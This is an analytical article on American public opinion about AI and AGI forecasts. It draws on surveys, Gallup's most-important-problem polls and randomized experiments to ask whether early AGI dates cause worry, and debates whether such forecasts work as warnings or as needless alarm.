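The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar gap in April and May 2026, when it asked its expert panel, its superforecasters and members of the public about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

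| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall effect will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| Median date for eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The last row is the most informative about forecasts. Compared with the experts, the public expects slower progress in AI and a smaller effect on society by 2040, but is more pessimistic about the result. Superforecasters have the earliest date and are the most positive, which suggests that early dates are not the main source of worry. This comparison is between groups, so it can't rule out that early dates worry some individuals.

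### Do forecasts cause the worry?

Americans' concern about AI has risen sharply once in recent years. In Pew's surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer. ChatGPT spread during those months, but well-known researchers also warned publicly about extinction, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. The share was then 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, although company heads continued to announce early dates for AGI, which suggests that repeating the forecasts added little to concern.

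The figure for YouGov's question on the end of humanity rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, according to Longterm Wiki. With about 1,000 people in each poll, chance alone would usually produce a difference of no more than four points, so the increase was probably real. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April, may not have caused it, because there was a lot of other AI news in those three months and few people in a national sample are likely to have read a long scenario about superintelligence.

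Experiments provide better evidence because they assign people to messages at random. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe and did not reduce concern about present harms such as bias. Participants remained much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

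So messages about risk can cause worry, at least briefly. But the headlines did not compare early and late AGI dates, and responses given minutes after reading don't show whether the worry lasts.

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed about 2,400 American adults. They told some that AI able to transform the economy might arrive by 2026, others that it might arrive by 2030 or by 2060, and gave the rest no date. The dates made people slightly more anxious about losing jobs to automation but hardly changed their support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income.

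Participants may not have believed the earliest date, or they may have already heard such claims many times. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few years' difference in a forecast makes the public anxious. Neither experiment tested news of a research result, such as a new benchmark score. The DeepSeek-R1 preprint alarmed investors within days, but share prices don't measure how the public felt.

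### The attention that did not come

The AI Futures Project expected AI to receive much more public attention than it has. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put OpenAI's annual revenue rate at about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario, but by August 2026 the survey the project used to track public attention had shown no increase.

Few Americans name computers or technology when Gallup's monthly poll asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words and can name more than one problem. In July the share was less than 0.5%, according to the table of results in Gallup (2026). Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows 1% in each of the next two readings, compared with 10% for immigration in the latest. In a poll of about 1,000 people, 1% is about ten people, so the increase could be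 chance.

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, published the year's best-known warning, an essay called *Something Big Is Happening*, on the social network X. He compared the moment to the weeks before the Covid pandemic and warned that office jobs were at risk. The essay drew tens of millions of views, and critics, including Marcus, accused him of hype. The same Gallup readings offer a rough check on its effect. The figure for technology stayed below 0.5% in February and March, reached 1% in April and fell back in May.

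View counts don't show how many people read the essay, or how many of them were Americans. Gallup's question also misses some worry about AI. A person who fears losing their job to it may answer "unemployment", and someone can be quite worried about AI but more worried about prices. The AI Futures Project wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to its members than it had a year before. Still, an essay that had made AI a leading national concern should have had some effect on the poll results.

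The combined estimate of 96 forecasters on Metaculus is that 11.7% of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology the most important problem in January 2028. That would be about twelve times the latest reading and slightly above immigration's present share. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He accepts that this will sound absurd to most Americans, since AI is missing from Gallup's list, but argues that AI is already deeply unpopular and that its effects are only beginning.

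### Warning or needless alarm?

People who publicise early dates often see them as a warning. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) sets out the political reasoning behind public engagement, which is that democratic governments respond to public demand, especially when voters rank an issue among the most important. On this view, the wide but shallow concern in the polls is a problem because it puts little pressure on anyone to act.

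A warning can also be worth giving even if the event probably won't happen. If preparing for AGI takes three years and there is a 20% chance that it arrives within that time, starting now may be sensible, even though four out of five such warnings will turn out to be early. Someone who judged the warnings only by whether AGI arrived on time would wrongly conclude that they were useless.

This defence works for forecasts that state a probability, but not for "next year for sure" or "AGI 2027", which express no doubt and will damage the forecasters' credibility if they prove wrong. A public that has seen several confident deadlines pass may also listen less to a later, better-founded warning, though none of the evidence here measures that effect.

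Critics see early AGI forecasts as alarmist or as marketing. An early date presents a company's product as the most important technology in history, even when the speaker calls it dangerous. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the Indian firm AiEnsured, told NDTV that he doubted Hassabis's shorter timeline because original training data is running short and current models can't capture some human behaviour. Marcus reports that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 came true. But he scored them himself, and predicting that AGI won't arrive in a given year has been right every year so far, so this record doesn't make him a reliable guide to when it will arrive.

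Lee objects to forecasting a date for AGI without defining AGI, because investors, regulators and people choosing a career all act on such dates while imagining different things. The experiment by Menon and Zhang suggests that the public reacts less to early dates than either those who offer them as warnings or their critics assume. If early dates hardly change support for any policy or raise anxiety, they are weak warnings but also do less harm than critics fear. The experiment did not include investors or governments, and they may react differently.

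Lee recommends that individuals ask what share of their own tasks AI can now finish without being checked, and how much that share has changed in six months. This is a smaller question than when AGI will arrive, and anyone can write down an answer today and grade it next year.
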